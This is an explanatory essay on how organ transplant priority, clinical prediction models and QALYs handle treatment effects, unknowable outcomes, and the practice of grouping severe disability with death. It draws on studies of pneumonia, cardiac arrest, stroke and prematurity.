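British policy already gives children some priority for donated organs. They get the first offer of livers from child donors, and of part of any adult liver that surgeons can divide. Someone who joins the list at 17 counts as an adult and doesn't get that priority unless they are very small. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reported that on 2 December 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority for adult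 donors' hearts from the following week. Children had previously ranked behind adults for those hearts, and doctors and families had protested that children waited five times as long. Because the protest was about waiting times, people can support the change without thinking that a child's life counts for more.

### What the review recommended

A committee reviewed the liver scheme in 2025. Its draft report proposed a large change, judging by the response that PSC Support published that September. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors often diagnose in patients in their twenties or thirties. The draft recommended:

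- a score based on need, including quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD
- no use of age as an "unadjusted variable"
- extra points for patients with certain diagnoses, with cancer and the rarer conditions brought into the same system
- a way for patients to appeal against their priority
- a calculator with which patients and doctors could work out a score.

The final version may differ from the draft. If it keeps the move from benefit to need, the loss of survival should be small. In the 2013 simulation, ranking by need fell only 1.4% short of ranking by benefit. But the change would not necessarily help younger patients. The present waiting-list model already predicts that they can wait longer, so ranking by its predictions alone would still put older patients first. UKELD uses blood tests but not age, and its median was the same in both Edinburgh age groups. How the new score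 treats age may therefore matter more to young adults than whether it ranks patients by need or benefit.

PSC Support agreed that the risk of death does not capture everything a patient needs, but it accepted the committee's finding that no well-tested measure of quality of life exists for this purpose. It was more worried about delay, because some changes agreed under the present scheme had still not been made after more than five years.

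The committee had finished its review by the end of 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work of implementing it. Rowe, a Leeds doctor, had served on the working group behind the 2022 revision, and Mumford heads transplant statistics at NHS Blood and Transplant. The organisation's statisticians had already begun to study the recommendations' likely effects, according to its *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research*. NHS Blood and Transplant does not appear to have announced a replacement for the Transplant Benefit Score since.

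## What if the outcome depends on the treatment patients received?

Most clinical prediction models make a single prediction, based on data from patients who received whatever treatment their doctors chose. A recorded death or recovery therefore reflects past care as well as illness, and a dangerous condition can look harmless because doctors treated it well. The British liver score instead makes two estimates, of how long a patient would live with a transplant and without one.

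### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes an American project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another model, made up of readable rules, included the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

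The pattern in the data was real, but it depended on treatment. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on the predictions might have sent such patients home without the care that had helped earlier ones survive.

The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew how to correct the error about asthma, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have looked low-risk because they got more intensive care. Logistic regression had picked up the same pattern for asthma, but the researchers could see and change the weight it gave to asthma.

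Intensive care may not be the whole explanation. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a conference talk, the doctors on the project also thought that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner.

Such patterns persist in newer data. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) examined three sets of intensive care records spanning three decades at one hospital system. In the most recent set, the risk of death is highest for patients with moderately raised creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, and falls sharply for those with severely raised creatinine, who were more likely to receive continuous dialysis.

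A model with this flaw can still suit other purposes. Caruana (2022) said in a talk that the pneumonia model was a good one for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare with the care they are likely to get, while a doctor who is thinking of sending a patient home needs to know what the patient's risk would be there.

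### Target specification bias

*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) calls this mismatch *target specification bias*: the outcome variable in the data differs from the outcome as decision-makers define it. In the pneumonia project, the labels recorded deaths under the care each patient received, but the doctors wanted to know who would die if everyone received the same care. The two differed even though death was the right event and the hospitals presumably counted it correctly.

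Let X be a patient's recorded characteristics, T the treatment given, and Yₜ whether the patient would die under treatment t. A model trained on hospital records estimates

P(Y = 1 | X) = Σₜ P(T = t | X) × P(Yₜ = 1 | X, T = t),

which is an average over the treatments that doctors gave to similar patients. Suppose 90% of patients with asthma went to intensive care, where 5% died, and 10% stayed at home, where 25% died. The model correctly predicts a 7% risk of death. If the patients who stayed at home were otherwise like the rest, the risk for someone the doctor sends home is 25%.

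Collecting more records from the same hospital would not expose the problem, because its doctors would still treat asthma patients differently. Adding treatment as a predictor often doesn't solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of a New Zealand model that puts one woman's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 11% if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she doesn't. People who take the medication have often had high blood pressure in the past, which the model does not take into account, so she should not conclude that the medication is harmful.

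Randomised trials avoid this difficulty because they assign treatment at random, but many are small and exclude the kinds of patients doctors see every day. Developers who use ordinary medical records need causal inference methods, which depend on assumptions about why some patients got the treatment and others did not.

### Which treatment should the model assume?

Tal compares the problem to measuring time. The official second is defined for an undisturbed caesium atom. No real clock meets that condition, so physicists estimate how far each clock falls short of it. Tal wants developers to judge a model's accuracy in the same way, against an imagined situation in which treatment does not vary with the patient. The comparison is useful, but physicists agree on what a second is, whereas patients, doctors, insurers and policymakers may, as Tal acknowledges, want different things from the same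 prediction.

An invented example shows how much can depend on the choice:

| Risk of death from pneumonia | No hospital care | Usual care | Ideal care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with asthma | 25% | 5% | 4% |
| Patient whose hospital is short of staff | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Patient with advanced cancer | 14% | 11% | 10% |

The patient with asthma has the highest risk without hospital care, the patient at the understaffed hospital has the highest risk with usual care, and the patient with cancer has the highest risk with ideal care. The first column shows which patient the illness threatens most. The second shows the risk if the quality of care stays the same. Using it helps the patient at the understaffed hospital if patients with high scores get extra support, but hurts her if doctors take a high score to mean that treatment is futile. The third column is a better guide to futility, but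 someone must decide what counts as ideal care and whether to plan around care the hospital can't yet provide.

We can estimate how much a hospital bed would help a patient by subtracting her risk with a bed from her risk without one, but we still have to choose whether to assume the hospital's usual care or the ideal care it should provide. For the patient at the understaffed hospital, a bed lowers the risk by 3 percentage points with usual care and by 12 with ideal care, so her claim to a bed is stronger if the hospital assumes ideal care.

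The assumption about treatment also needs to cover later decisions. *Risk‐Based Decision Making* (Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the choice between vaginal birth and a caesarean. Doctors can reconsider that choice during labour, so "the risk without a caesarean" could mean the risk if the woman never has one or the risk if she doesn't have one now but might later.

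### When nobody can know the outcome

More than 150,000 Americans a year enter the hospital after resuscitation from cardiac arrest, many of them in a coma. If doctors see no chance that a patient will wake, the family usually chooses to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Nobody finds out whether the patient would have recovered, even though a model meant to guide such decisions has to predict that outcome.

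Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied 2,676 of these patients at one American medical centre. They defined recovery as following spoken commands and leaving hospital alive, which on the usual grading scale can include people who depend on others. The outcome is known for 1,026 patients, because life support continued, and unknowable for the other 1,650 (62%). Schoeffer and colleagues call it *label indeterminacy* when some labels are unknowable and every way of filling them in relies on arbitrary choices or assumptions that nobody can check.

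They built ten models that differed only in how they handled the missing labels. Four used the hospital's records alone. The other six also used estimates from a panel of 38 international experts, three of whom had reviewed each case. Five of the ten show the range:

| Treatment of patients taken off life support | AUC where the outcome is known | Share of these patients with a predicted chance of recovery of 1% or less |
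|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Assume none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient who stayed on life support | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use all three experts' estimates | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Use the most optimistic expert's estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |

For 323 of the patients taken off life support, about one in five, at least one model predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less and another a chance above 10%. Doctors often use 1% as the cutoff for continuing life support, so the models would have supported very different decisions. Recalibrating the models would not remove this disagreement, since 74 patients ranked in the bottom third on one model and the top third on another. Yet the models' AUCs were almost identical, because the researchers could calculate them only for patients with known outcomes.

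Part of the spread comes from how the researchers converted the experts' answers into numbers. The experts chose ranges, such as "above 1% and up to 5%", and the researchers used the top of each range, which raised the predictions of the models trained on those answers. But this cannot explain the gap between 23.4% and 52.0%, because the models that produced those figures did not use the experts' answers.

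Schoeffer and colleagues point out that one of the ten methods, assuming that every withdrawal was correct, makes little sense in a model meant to improve such decisions. The other nine still give estimates from 0.6% to 44%. A team might prefer the most optimistic estimate because it thinks the worst mistake is letting someone die who would have woken. That value judgment is reasonable, but it would be hidden in the label. Showing families the range of estimates would let them decide how small a chance is worth pursuing.

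*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's full results. In 64% of 1,431 deaths, at least one expert thought the patient had had at least a 1% chance of recovery, and in 16%, all the experts who reviewed the case thought so. The median estimate was below 1%, so these results do not mean that most of the patients would have recovered. The 1,431 deaths include 564 from organ failure or another cardiac arrest.

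The experts may have been too pessimistic, because they knew that these patients had died and had trained in a field where withdrawing treatment hides doctors' mistakes. But they did recognise good prospects. The researchers included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and the experts' median answer was that the patient would more likely than not wake and survive.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

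If a model predicts death and doctors withdraw life support because of it, the prediction comes true even if the patient would otherwise have survived. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling in less obvious ways. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer but wants to spare some patients the side effects. The centre builds a model of six-month survival and stops treating the patients with the worst predictions, who have fast-growing tumours. Because fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy, these patients lose the most from going untreated, and their early deaths match the model's predictions.

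With invented numbers for 200 patients, the result might look like this:

| | Survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survivors when the model guides treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With only two possible predictions, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deceased patients who had fast-growing ones. It rises from (60/100 + 60/100)/2 = 0.60 before the change to (60/80 + 80/120)/2 = 0.71 after it, so the model appears to have improved even though twenty more people die.

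Checking calibration does show that something has changed, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients now survive. But calibration also worsens when a model improves outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after it is introduced has made no difference to outcomes. Either doctors treated patients as before, or they changed a treatment that had no effect. If the centre retrained its model on the new records, the predictions would be correct again and the harmful policy would look justified.

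The AUC can also make a useful model look worse. When doctors use a model to give an effective drug to high-risk patients, the drug brings those patients' risk closer to everyone else's, and the AUC may fall. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might then abandon the model.

The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. They show that a model can be accurate and still unsafe, but not how often models cause this kind of harm. To find out whether a particular model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving it to randomly chosen clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

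### Labels that exist only for tested patients

Researchers call labels *selective* when they exist only for patients whom doctors chose to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* examines how such labels affect models of heart attacks and unstable angina, which is chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart. The definitive test involves passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries, which doctors do for only a few patients.

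The researchers trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from tested patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass within ten days. Among tested patients, the AUCs were between 0.74 and 0.77. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits by untested patients and checked who had a major cardiovascular event within 30 days. The AUCs fell to between 0.38 and 0.48. A value below 0.5 means patients with higher scores tended to be at lower risk.

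This happens because doctors usually give the invasive test to a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else worries them, such as severe symptoms or a blood result. Many of these patients turn out to be ill. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore be associated with more disease, and a model that learns this pattern will give high scores to untested people with healthy hearts.

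The choice of outcome made a large difference. Using records from a Chinese hospital where every patient had had the invasive test, the researchers trained further models on particular diagnoses and applied them to the same untested patients:

| Diagnosis the model learned to predict | AUC for major cardiovascular events in untested patients |
|---|---|
| Heart attack from a fully or almost fully blocked artery | 0.71 |
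| Any heart attack or unstable angina | 0.52 |
| Unstable angina | 0.31 |

A blocked artery often shows on an ECG, but unstable angina may not. The broad diagnosis includes both, so the model trained to predict it learned a useful pattern and a misleading one that nearly cancelled each other out.

The untested patients had no definitive diagnosis, so the researchers had to judge the models on later events. Some of the fall in AUC may come from that change of outcome, but the change doesn't easily explain why the ranking reversed or why the diagnoses differed so much. A type of heart attack that may also leave the ECG looking normal still gave an AUC of 0.68, which fits the theory less well. Even so, the study is a good reason to train ECG models on a narrower outcome than the one doctors care about. But such a model may miss patients with unstable angina, who would have to rely on other tests.

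### Does a risk of death show who needs palliative care?

Palliative care aims to relieve the symptoms and distress of serious illness. It often begins only in the last weeks or months of life, partly because doctors overestimate how long patients will live. Several teams have therefore built models that predict death within a year and use the score to suggest which patients might need palliative care.

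The assumed treatment is less of a problem when patients and doctors are planning ahead, because they want to know what will probably happen under usual care. Van Geloven and colleagues list care planning among the uses that suit ordinary prediction models. The problem returns if doctors use the score as a reason to stop treatment, because stopping can bring about the predicted outcome.

The larger weakness is that a date of death doesn't capture pain, breathlessness, fear, the strain on a family or what the patient wants. This is why the model that predicted death perfectly in the earlier example missed 40 of the 100 patients who would have benefited. The labels can also reflect earlier decisions about care, because some developers define the outcome as death or discharge to a hospice.

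An imperfect proxy can still be useful when a false alarm leads only to a conversation. Suppose a cancer clinic has a model that predicts death within six months. The clinic sends clinicians a list of their high-risk patients, with a reminder to ask about each patient's goals and wishes. A patient on the list who lives for years loses little by having that conversation early. If the clinic used the list to decide whose chemotherapy to stop, the same error could shorten that patient's life. Patients the model misses are no worse off than before, unless clinicians assume that anyone not on the list can wait.

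The clinic could test whether the lists help by running the kind of trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend, giving the lists to randomly chosen clinicians and counting the conversations that follow. Any increase might be due to the reminders alone. To find out whether the predictions contributed, the clinic would need a third group of clinicians who got reminders without predictions.

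## Why do some models group severe disability with death?

The patients Schoeffer and colleagues counted as recovered after cardiac arrest could include people who needed daily help from others. Most researchers in the field would classify these patients as having a "poor outcome", along with everyone who died. Researchers who study strokes or very premature babies often combine death and disability in a similar way.

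### Where researchers draw the line

After a cardiac arrest, doctors usually grade patients on the Cerebral Performance Category (CPC), a five-point scale:

| Grade | State |
|---|---|
| CPC 1 | Able to work and lead a normal life |
| CPC 2 | Moderate disability, but independent in daily life |
| CPC 3 | Conscious, but dependent on others for daily support |
| CPC 4 | Coma or vegetative state |
| CPC 5 | Death |

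According to the 2025 guideline from ERC and ESICM, the European societies for resuscitation and intensive care medicine, most studies until 2006 counted only CPC 4 and 5 as poor outcomes. Researchers then began to add CPC 3, which describes survivors who are conscious but dependent, and 90 of 94 studies in a 2020 review did so. This changed the classification of these survivors' outcome from good to poor, although their lives were no different.

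Some models also count milder disability as a poor outcome. *Predicting neurological outcome in adult patients with cardiac arrest* reviews three risk scores. Two of them, OHCA and CAHP, predict CPC 3 to 5. The third, GO-FAR, also classes CPC 2 as poor, so it groups people who live independently but struggle at work with people who die.

After a stroke, the usual scale is the modified Rankin Scale (mRS):

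| Grade | State |
|---|---|
| 0 | No symptoms |
| 1 | Some symptoms, but able to do all usual activities |
| 2 | Unable to do everything as before, but independent |
| 3 | Needs some help, but walks unaided |
| 4 | Needs help with walking and bodily needs |
| 5 | Bedridden, incontinent and in need of constant care |
| 6 | Death |

Stroke doctors generally regard grades 0 to 2 as a success, according to *A comprehensive review for artificial intelligence on neuroimaging in rehabilitation*. *Part 11* (2025), the American Heart Association's guideline on care after cardiac arrest, reports that most cardiac arrest studies using the scale also count grade 3 as a success. A person who walks unaided but needs help with shopping is therefore usually classed as having a poor outcome after a stroke but a good one after a cardiac arrest.

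For very premature babies, researchers use a checklist. Synnes, Chera and colleagues (2023), in *Redefining Neurodevelopmental Impairment*, give the Canadian definition of "severe neurodevelopmental impairment", which doctors apply when a child is about a year and a half old. One of these is enough:

- a score below 70, where 100 is average, on a standard test of thinking, language, movement or everyday skills
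- a need for hearing aids or cochlear implants
- impaired vision in both eyes
- cerebral palsy that seriously limits movement.

Many trials then add death to make the composite outcome "death or neurodevelopmental impairment". If such a trial used the Canadian checklist, a toddler who wears hearing aids would count the same as one who died.

### Two patients with the same risk

Consider two invented patients in a coma after cardiac arrest:

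| | Death | Severe disability | Good recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient X | 60% | 5% | 35% |
| Patient Y | 10% | 55% | 35% |

A model of "poor outcome" gives both patients a risk of 65%. Even if that figure is perfectly calibrated, it leaves out what the families most need to know. X will probably die, but if he survives, he has a good chance of recovering well (35 out of 40). Y will almost certainly live, but more likely than not with a severe disability. If severe disability here means CPC 3, the cutoff most researchers used before 2006 would give X a 60% risk of a poor outcome and Y a 10% risk.

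The composite contains a hidden weight. Let a good recovery be worth 1, death 0 and severe disability u. The expected values are

X: 0.35 + 0.05u

Y: 0.35 + 0.55u

so Y's prospects are better by 0.5u. The two are equal only if u is 0, meaning that life with a severe disability is worth exactly as much as death. Anyone who thinks it is better than death should prefer Y's prospects, and anyone who thinks it is worse should prefer X's.

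The dividing line also determines which predictions count as false alarms. If a patient wakes up conscious but dependent, a prediction of a poor outcome was right if poor means CPC 3 to 5 and wrong if it means CPC 4 or 5. In a survey of 640 healthcare workers that ERC and ESICM cite, 51% wanted no more than one false alarm per thousand patients who might otherwise recover, when a prediction could lead doctors to withdraw life support. A test with no false alarms under the usual definition, CPC 3 to 5, could still predict a poor outcome for patients who would have woken.

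The term "poor neurological outcome" can mislead, because it can include people whose brains had recovered. In a European study of 4,646 patients, 4.2% woke from their coma and then died in hospital, often from causes outside the brain. On the CPC, these patients count as dead and therefore as having a poor outcome.

### Why researchers combine them

One reason is that combining the two outcomes can increase statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. Suppose 20% of patients die, 40% die or become severely disabled, and a treatment cuts both figures by a quarter. By the usual standards, a trial needs about 920 patients in each group to detect the fall in deaths but only about 360 to detect the fall in the combined outcome. Extremely premature babies are few, so this difference can determine whether a trial is possible. The advantage shrinks or disappears if the treatment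 affects only one of the two events. Splitting a graded scale into two categories reduces power, as *Patient centered outcomes in stroke* notes for the mRS.

Death is also a competing event, because a baby who dies can't take a developmental test at 18 months. Counting impairment only among survivors can make a life-saving treatment look harmful, as in this invented comparison of two treatments:

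| Of 100 premature babies | No treatment | Treatment P | Treatment Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Survived with severe impairment | 14 | 20 | 24 |
| Survived without it | 56 | 60 | 56 |
| Impaired share of survivors | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Death or impairment | 44 | 40 | 44 |

Both treatments save ten babies but raise the share of survivors with an impairment, which by itself makes both look harmful. The composite correctly shows P to be an improvement, but it makes Q look useless because all ten babies Q saves have a severe impairment. *Integrating parent voices into research at the extremes of prematurity* (Callahan, Katheria and colleagues, 2024) objects that such composites wrongly equate death with illness or disability. It also suggests that crude outcomes may be one reason several large trials in newborns found no difference between treatments.

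The third reason is a judgment about particular lives. Some people would rather die than live at grade 5 of the mRS, as *Health Utility Weighting of the Modified Rankin Scale* points out. Researchers have tried to measure this with utilities, on a scale where 1 is full health, 0 is death and a negative number is worse than death. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of health utility values* pooled four studies of stroke patients and arrived at these averages:

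| mRS grade | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.04 |

The four studies differed on grade 5. Two placed it above death and two below. If the averages are roughly right, they could justify grouping grade 5 with death, but not grade 4, and especially not grade 3, which has more than half the value of full health. Yet the usual cutoff in stroke research groups all three grades with death.

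### What patients, parents and the public think

Parents of premature children often disagree with the medical labels. In *Parental and Medical Classification of Neurodevelopment in Children Born Preterm* (2025), researchers asked the parents of 1,098 children born before 29 weeks whether their child was developing normally or had a mild to moderate or a severe impairment. Only 12% of parents whose children met the medical definition of severe impairment agreed that it was severe. Overall agreement was poor (kappa 0.30, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). Parents and doctors differed over test scores for thinking, language and movement but not significantly over cerebral palsy.

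Synnes and colleagues put a similar question to 827 people, mostly parents and other family members but also health professionals. Each read short descriptions of toddlers from a set of ten, all of whom met the Canadian definition of severe impairment. The share who called a child's condition severe ranged from 5% for a delay in thinking skills to 55% for cerebral palsy with delayed language. Median health ratings were between 6 and 8 out of 10. Health professionals and other non-parents gave much the same answers as parents, which suggests that people judge a child's condition differently when they read a description than when they see a label.

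These results are strong evidence against treating everything on the checklist as equally bad. They are weaker evidence about the most disabled children, because the descriptions came from the milder end of the category and many respondents were recruited through online support groups. Parents of toddlers may also not know yet which problems will last, and doctors don't know either. In one trial, about half the children with a severe impairment on the early test no longer had one at age five.

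Views on whether survival matters more than disability depend on who is asked. *Balancing key stakeholder priorities and ethical principles to design a trial* interviewed 18 parents about a dangerous complication of twin pregnancy. All 18 ranked live birth first out of 13 outcomes, and only nine ranked childhood disability at all. *Patient preferences for outcomes in critical care trials (OPTICS)* surveyed 31 people with an average age of 72, who ranked permanent brain dysfunction first and death after a long illness near the bottom. Of the 27 who answered a further question, 24 would accept a treatment with a higher death rate if survivors had a better quality of life. These people were thinking about the end of their own lives, whereas the parents were thinking about the start of a child's. Most of them were also imagining disability rather than living with it.

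*Values and Preferences of Preterm Infants' Health Outcomes* (Ringsten, Färnqvist and colleagues, 2026) is the largest summary of views on prematurity, covering 24 studies and 4,613 people. Parents and people born prematurely valued survival most. Health professionals valued it less when severe disability was likely, and many doctors and some parents rated survival with a very severe disability as worse than death. Opinions varied widely within each group, and Ringsten and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

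People living with a disability after treatment are often more positive about their lives than the scales suggest. According to the neuroimaging review, more than half of patients who have part of the skull removed to relieve swelling after a stroke are left with moderate to severe disability, yet they report being satisfied with their lives. *Prognostication after cardiac arrest* notes that the CPC agrees poorly with patients' own accounts of their quality of life. These self-reports miss people too badly injured to answer, so they provide little evidence about the worst outcomes.

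### The disability-rights objection

Disability-rights critics also object that counting a disabled survivor the same as a dead patient assigns no value to saving the disabled person's life. If doctors use such a composite to decide whose treatment to continue, a patient like Y has no better claim than X, even though Y is one-sixth as likely to die.

The grades also depend on the help a person can get. *Economic burden of Cardiac Arrest in Spain* reproduces the full wording of CPC 3, which includes people who live at home "with exceptional family effort". Paid carers or an adapted flat could make exceptional effort unnecessary without any change in the person's brain. Someone who already needed daily help before a stroke cannot reach grade 2 on the mRS even if they return fully to their former life, so a model that ignores their starting point will always predict a poor outcome for them.

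Callahan and colleagues attribute their own field's focus on test scores partly to ableism, meaning prejudice against disabled people. One of the colleagues, Rebecca Pearce, gave birth at 25 weeks to twins, one of whom died. When a doctor told her that the other, Maren, was developing chronic lung disease, Pearce could not tell from the diagnosis what she wanted to know: whether she could take Maren home, how often they would have to return to hospital and whether Maren could go to a birthday party.

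Researchers can argue that a trial of a treatment to protect the brain has to count brain injury as a bad result, and that doing so doesn't imply anything about the worth of disabled people. This is a good reason to measure disability, but it doesn't explain why disability should count as much as death. A trial could treat disability as a real but smaller loss.

### Alternatives to a single line

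The simplest change is to report death and disability separately, so that a family can apply its own weights to X's 60% and 5%. *Outcome from out-of-hospital cardiac arrest managed by the pre-hospital emergency medical system*, a study from Martinique, put CPC 3 and 4 in one group and CPC 5 in another. Someone must still decide what counts as severe, and this grouping combines people who are awake with people in a vegetative state. The figures also need a clear denominator, because Y's risk of severe disability is 55% at the outset but 61% if she survives.

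A model can instead give a probability for every grade. This keeps the most information, though seven probabilities are a lot for a family to absorb. Trials that compare outcomes across the whole scale have to rank the grades, usually with death last, even though some people consider grade 5 worse than death. Their results can be hard to interpret, since a general shift towards better grades doesn't show how many people avoided each outcome.

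Utility weighting replaces the grades with numbers like those in the table above. DAWN, a trial of clot removal after stroke, used a weighted mRS as one of its two main outcomes. With the pooled weights, and a good recovery still worth 1, the comparison between X and Y depends on what "severe" means:

| Meaning of severe disability | Patient X | Patient Y |
|---|---|---|
| mRS 4 (utility 0.26) | 0.36 | 0.49 |
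| mRS 5 (utility −0.04) | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Y does much better in the first row and slightly worse in the second. The weights make explicit the value judgment that the composite hides, but they average over people who disagree. They also depend on who answers and how researchers turn the answers into numbers. For example, *Utility-weighted modified rankin scale scores in patients with ischemic stroke* (Irie, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) combined 1,452 Japanese patients' reports about their own health with values specific to Japan.

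Researchers can also rank patients by everything that happened to them, from the best combination of events to the worst, an approach called desirability of outcome ranking. Most trials that rank events have let clinicians set the order, as *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints* observes, even though patients and doctors differ over which events matter most. Callahan and colleagues suggest a variant in which the best outcome scores 100%, death scores 0%, and parents or others choose a score for everything in between. Parents can give a child with hearing aids a score close to 100%, but nobody can score any outcome below death.

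### Guidelines and models in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on cardiac arrest has mostly kept the grouping. The European Resuscitation Council and the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine still divide outcomes into good and poor, for clarity and for statistical reasons, though they acknowledge there is no universal agreement on what "poor" means. The American Heart Association criticises studies that use this division for leaving out detail and ignoring patients' own preferences. Its guideline now has separate recommendations for predicting favourable and unfavourable outcomes, because a test may be good at predicting one and bad at predicting the other, but it still groups severe disability with death.

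In *ALS 3511 (Part 1)*, a review of new evidence for the international committee behind resuscitation guidelines, Sandroni and D'Arrigo (2026) again define a poor outcome as CPC 3 to 5 or mRS 4 to 6. *Point-of-care testing for pre-hospital stratification after out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (March 2026), a study of a risk score for use before patients reach hospital, also groups severe disability with death. The score predicts CPC 3 to 5 at 30 days, although guidelines put the point of greatest recovery at three to six months. The researchers recorded deaths separately, so they have the data to tell patients like X and Y apart.

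Canada's follow-up network for premature babies has changed more. After the surveys of parents, it reviewed everything its clinics measure. Parents, clinicians and researchers agreed on new priorities, including the child's well-being, daily functioning, breathing, feeding and sleep, and the mental health of caregivers. To keep the assessments from getting longer, the network dropped an older item for each one it added.

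## How does a QALY value life with a disability?

Health economists use utilities, like those for the grades of disability after a stroke, to weight years of life. A *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, is a year multiplied by the utility of the person's health, so a year in full health counts as 1. Health systems use QALYs mainly to decide which treatments to pay for. NICE, which assesses new treatments for the National Health Service in England and Wales, bases its recommendations largely on what each extra QALY costs.

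### How economists build a QALY

Patients first describe their health, often on a questionnaire called EQ-5D. It has one question each on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, but none on whether the patient has a good life. The newer version has five possible answers to each question, so it can distinguish 5⁵ = 3,125 health states.

Other people, usually members of the public, then value each state, which most of them have to imagine. In a *time trade-off*, an interviewer asks someone to imagine living for t years in the state and then offers x years in full health instead. The interviewer raises or lowers x until the person finds the two equally good, and the weight is x/t. Someone who finds ten years in the state as good as six in full health gives it a weight of 0.6.

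The benefit of a treatment is the difference between a patient's QALYs with it and without it:

QALYs gained = Σ S₁Q₁ − Σ S₀Q₀

For each year, S is the chance of being alive and Q is the weight, with treatment (1) and without it (0).

Suppose two people will die immediately without treatment but live ten more years with it. One would live those years in full health and gain 10 QALYs. The other has a permanent disability with a weight of 0.6 and would gain 6. If the treatments cost the same and the health system can afford only one, it gets more QALYs by saving the person without the disability.

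The weights can also work in a disabled person's favour, because the lower a condition's weight, the more QALYs a cure gains. *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities* (John, Millum and Wasserman, 2016) gives an example in which surgery to cure paraplegia (weight 0.55) gains 18 QALYs over 40 years, while surgery to cure an unstable ankle (weight 0.80) gains 8. But the lower weight for paraplegia also weakens the case for saving the life of someone who will go on living with it.

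### Double jeopardy

The best-known objection comes from the British philosopher John Harris, in *QALYfying the value of life* (1987). Harris accepted using QALYs to choose between treatments for one patient. Most people would rather have one healthy year than three in severe discomfort, so the treatment with more QALYs is usually better for them. But someone who prefers the healthy year for himself has not agreed that a stranger should get a healthy year while he dies.

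Harris illustrates the difference with seven people who will all die without treatment. Six would gain one year each. The seventh, George, would gain seven years, but his operation costs five times as much as each of the others'. George's operation therefore provides 1.4 years for what one year costs for the others, so a health system that maximises QALYs treats him first and may let the other six die. Each of the seven would prefer seven years to one, but the six can hold that preference without having to agree that George should be treated first.

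Harris calls the effect on disabled people *double jeopardy*. Someone is disabled by an accident, and the disability then counts against her when she needs treatment to stay alive. In his view, the value of a life is mainly its value to the person living it, so two people who both want to go on living have equal claims. He thinks health services should save as many lives as possible and, with rare exceptions, do that before spending money on improving quality of life.

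The objection is easier to accept than the alternative, a rule that puts life-saving first. John and colleagues point out that most people would rather cure a large number of patients of lifelong pain than keep one patient alive for a few more days. Such a rule also needs a way to count life-saving treatments. If one patient needs seven procedures to live for 20 years and another needs only one, it would be odd to give the first patient seven times the priority.

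### Choosing without knowing who you will be

*Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation* (Singer, McKie and colleagues, 1995) defended QALYs. Singer and colleagues noted that when a treatment improves quality of life, QALYs usually favour people in poor health, because they have more to gain. They conceded that disabled people can get lower priority for life-saving treatment, but denied that this is unjust. They borrowed the *veil of ignorance* from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they did not know their own position in it.

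Suppose you have an equal chance of being either of the two people who could gain ten years. The expected gain depends on the rule:

| Rule | Expected QALYs |
|---|---|
| Save the person without the disability | ½ × 10 = 5 |
| Toss a coin | ¼ × 10 + ¼ × 6 = 4 |
| Save the person with the disability | ½ × 6 = 3 |

A self-interested person who wants the highest expected value would choose the first rule. The Pomona College course notes *QALYs and the original position* observe that Singer and colleagues didn't make their argument in terms of expected value, though the argument is stronger that way.

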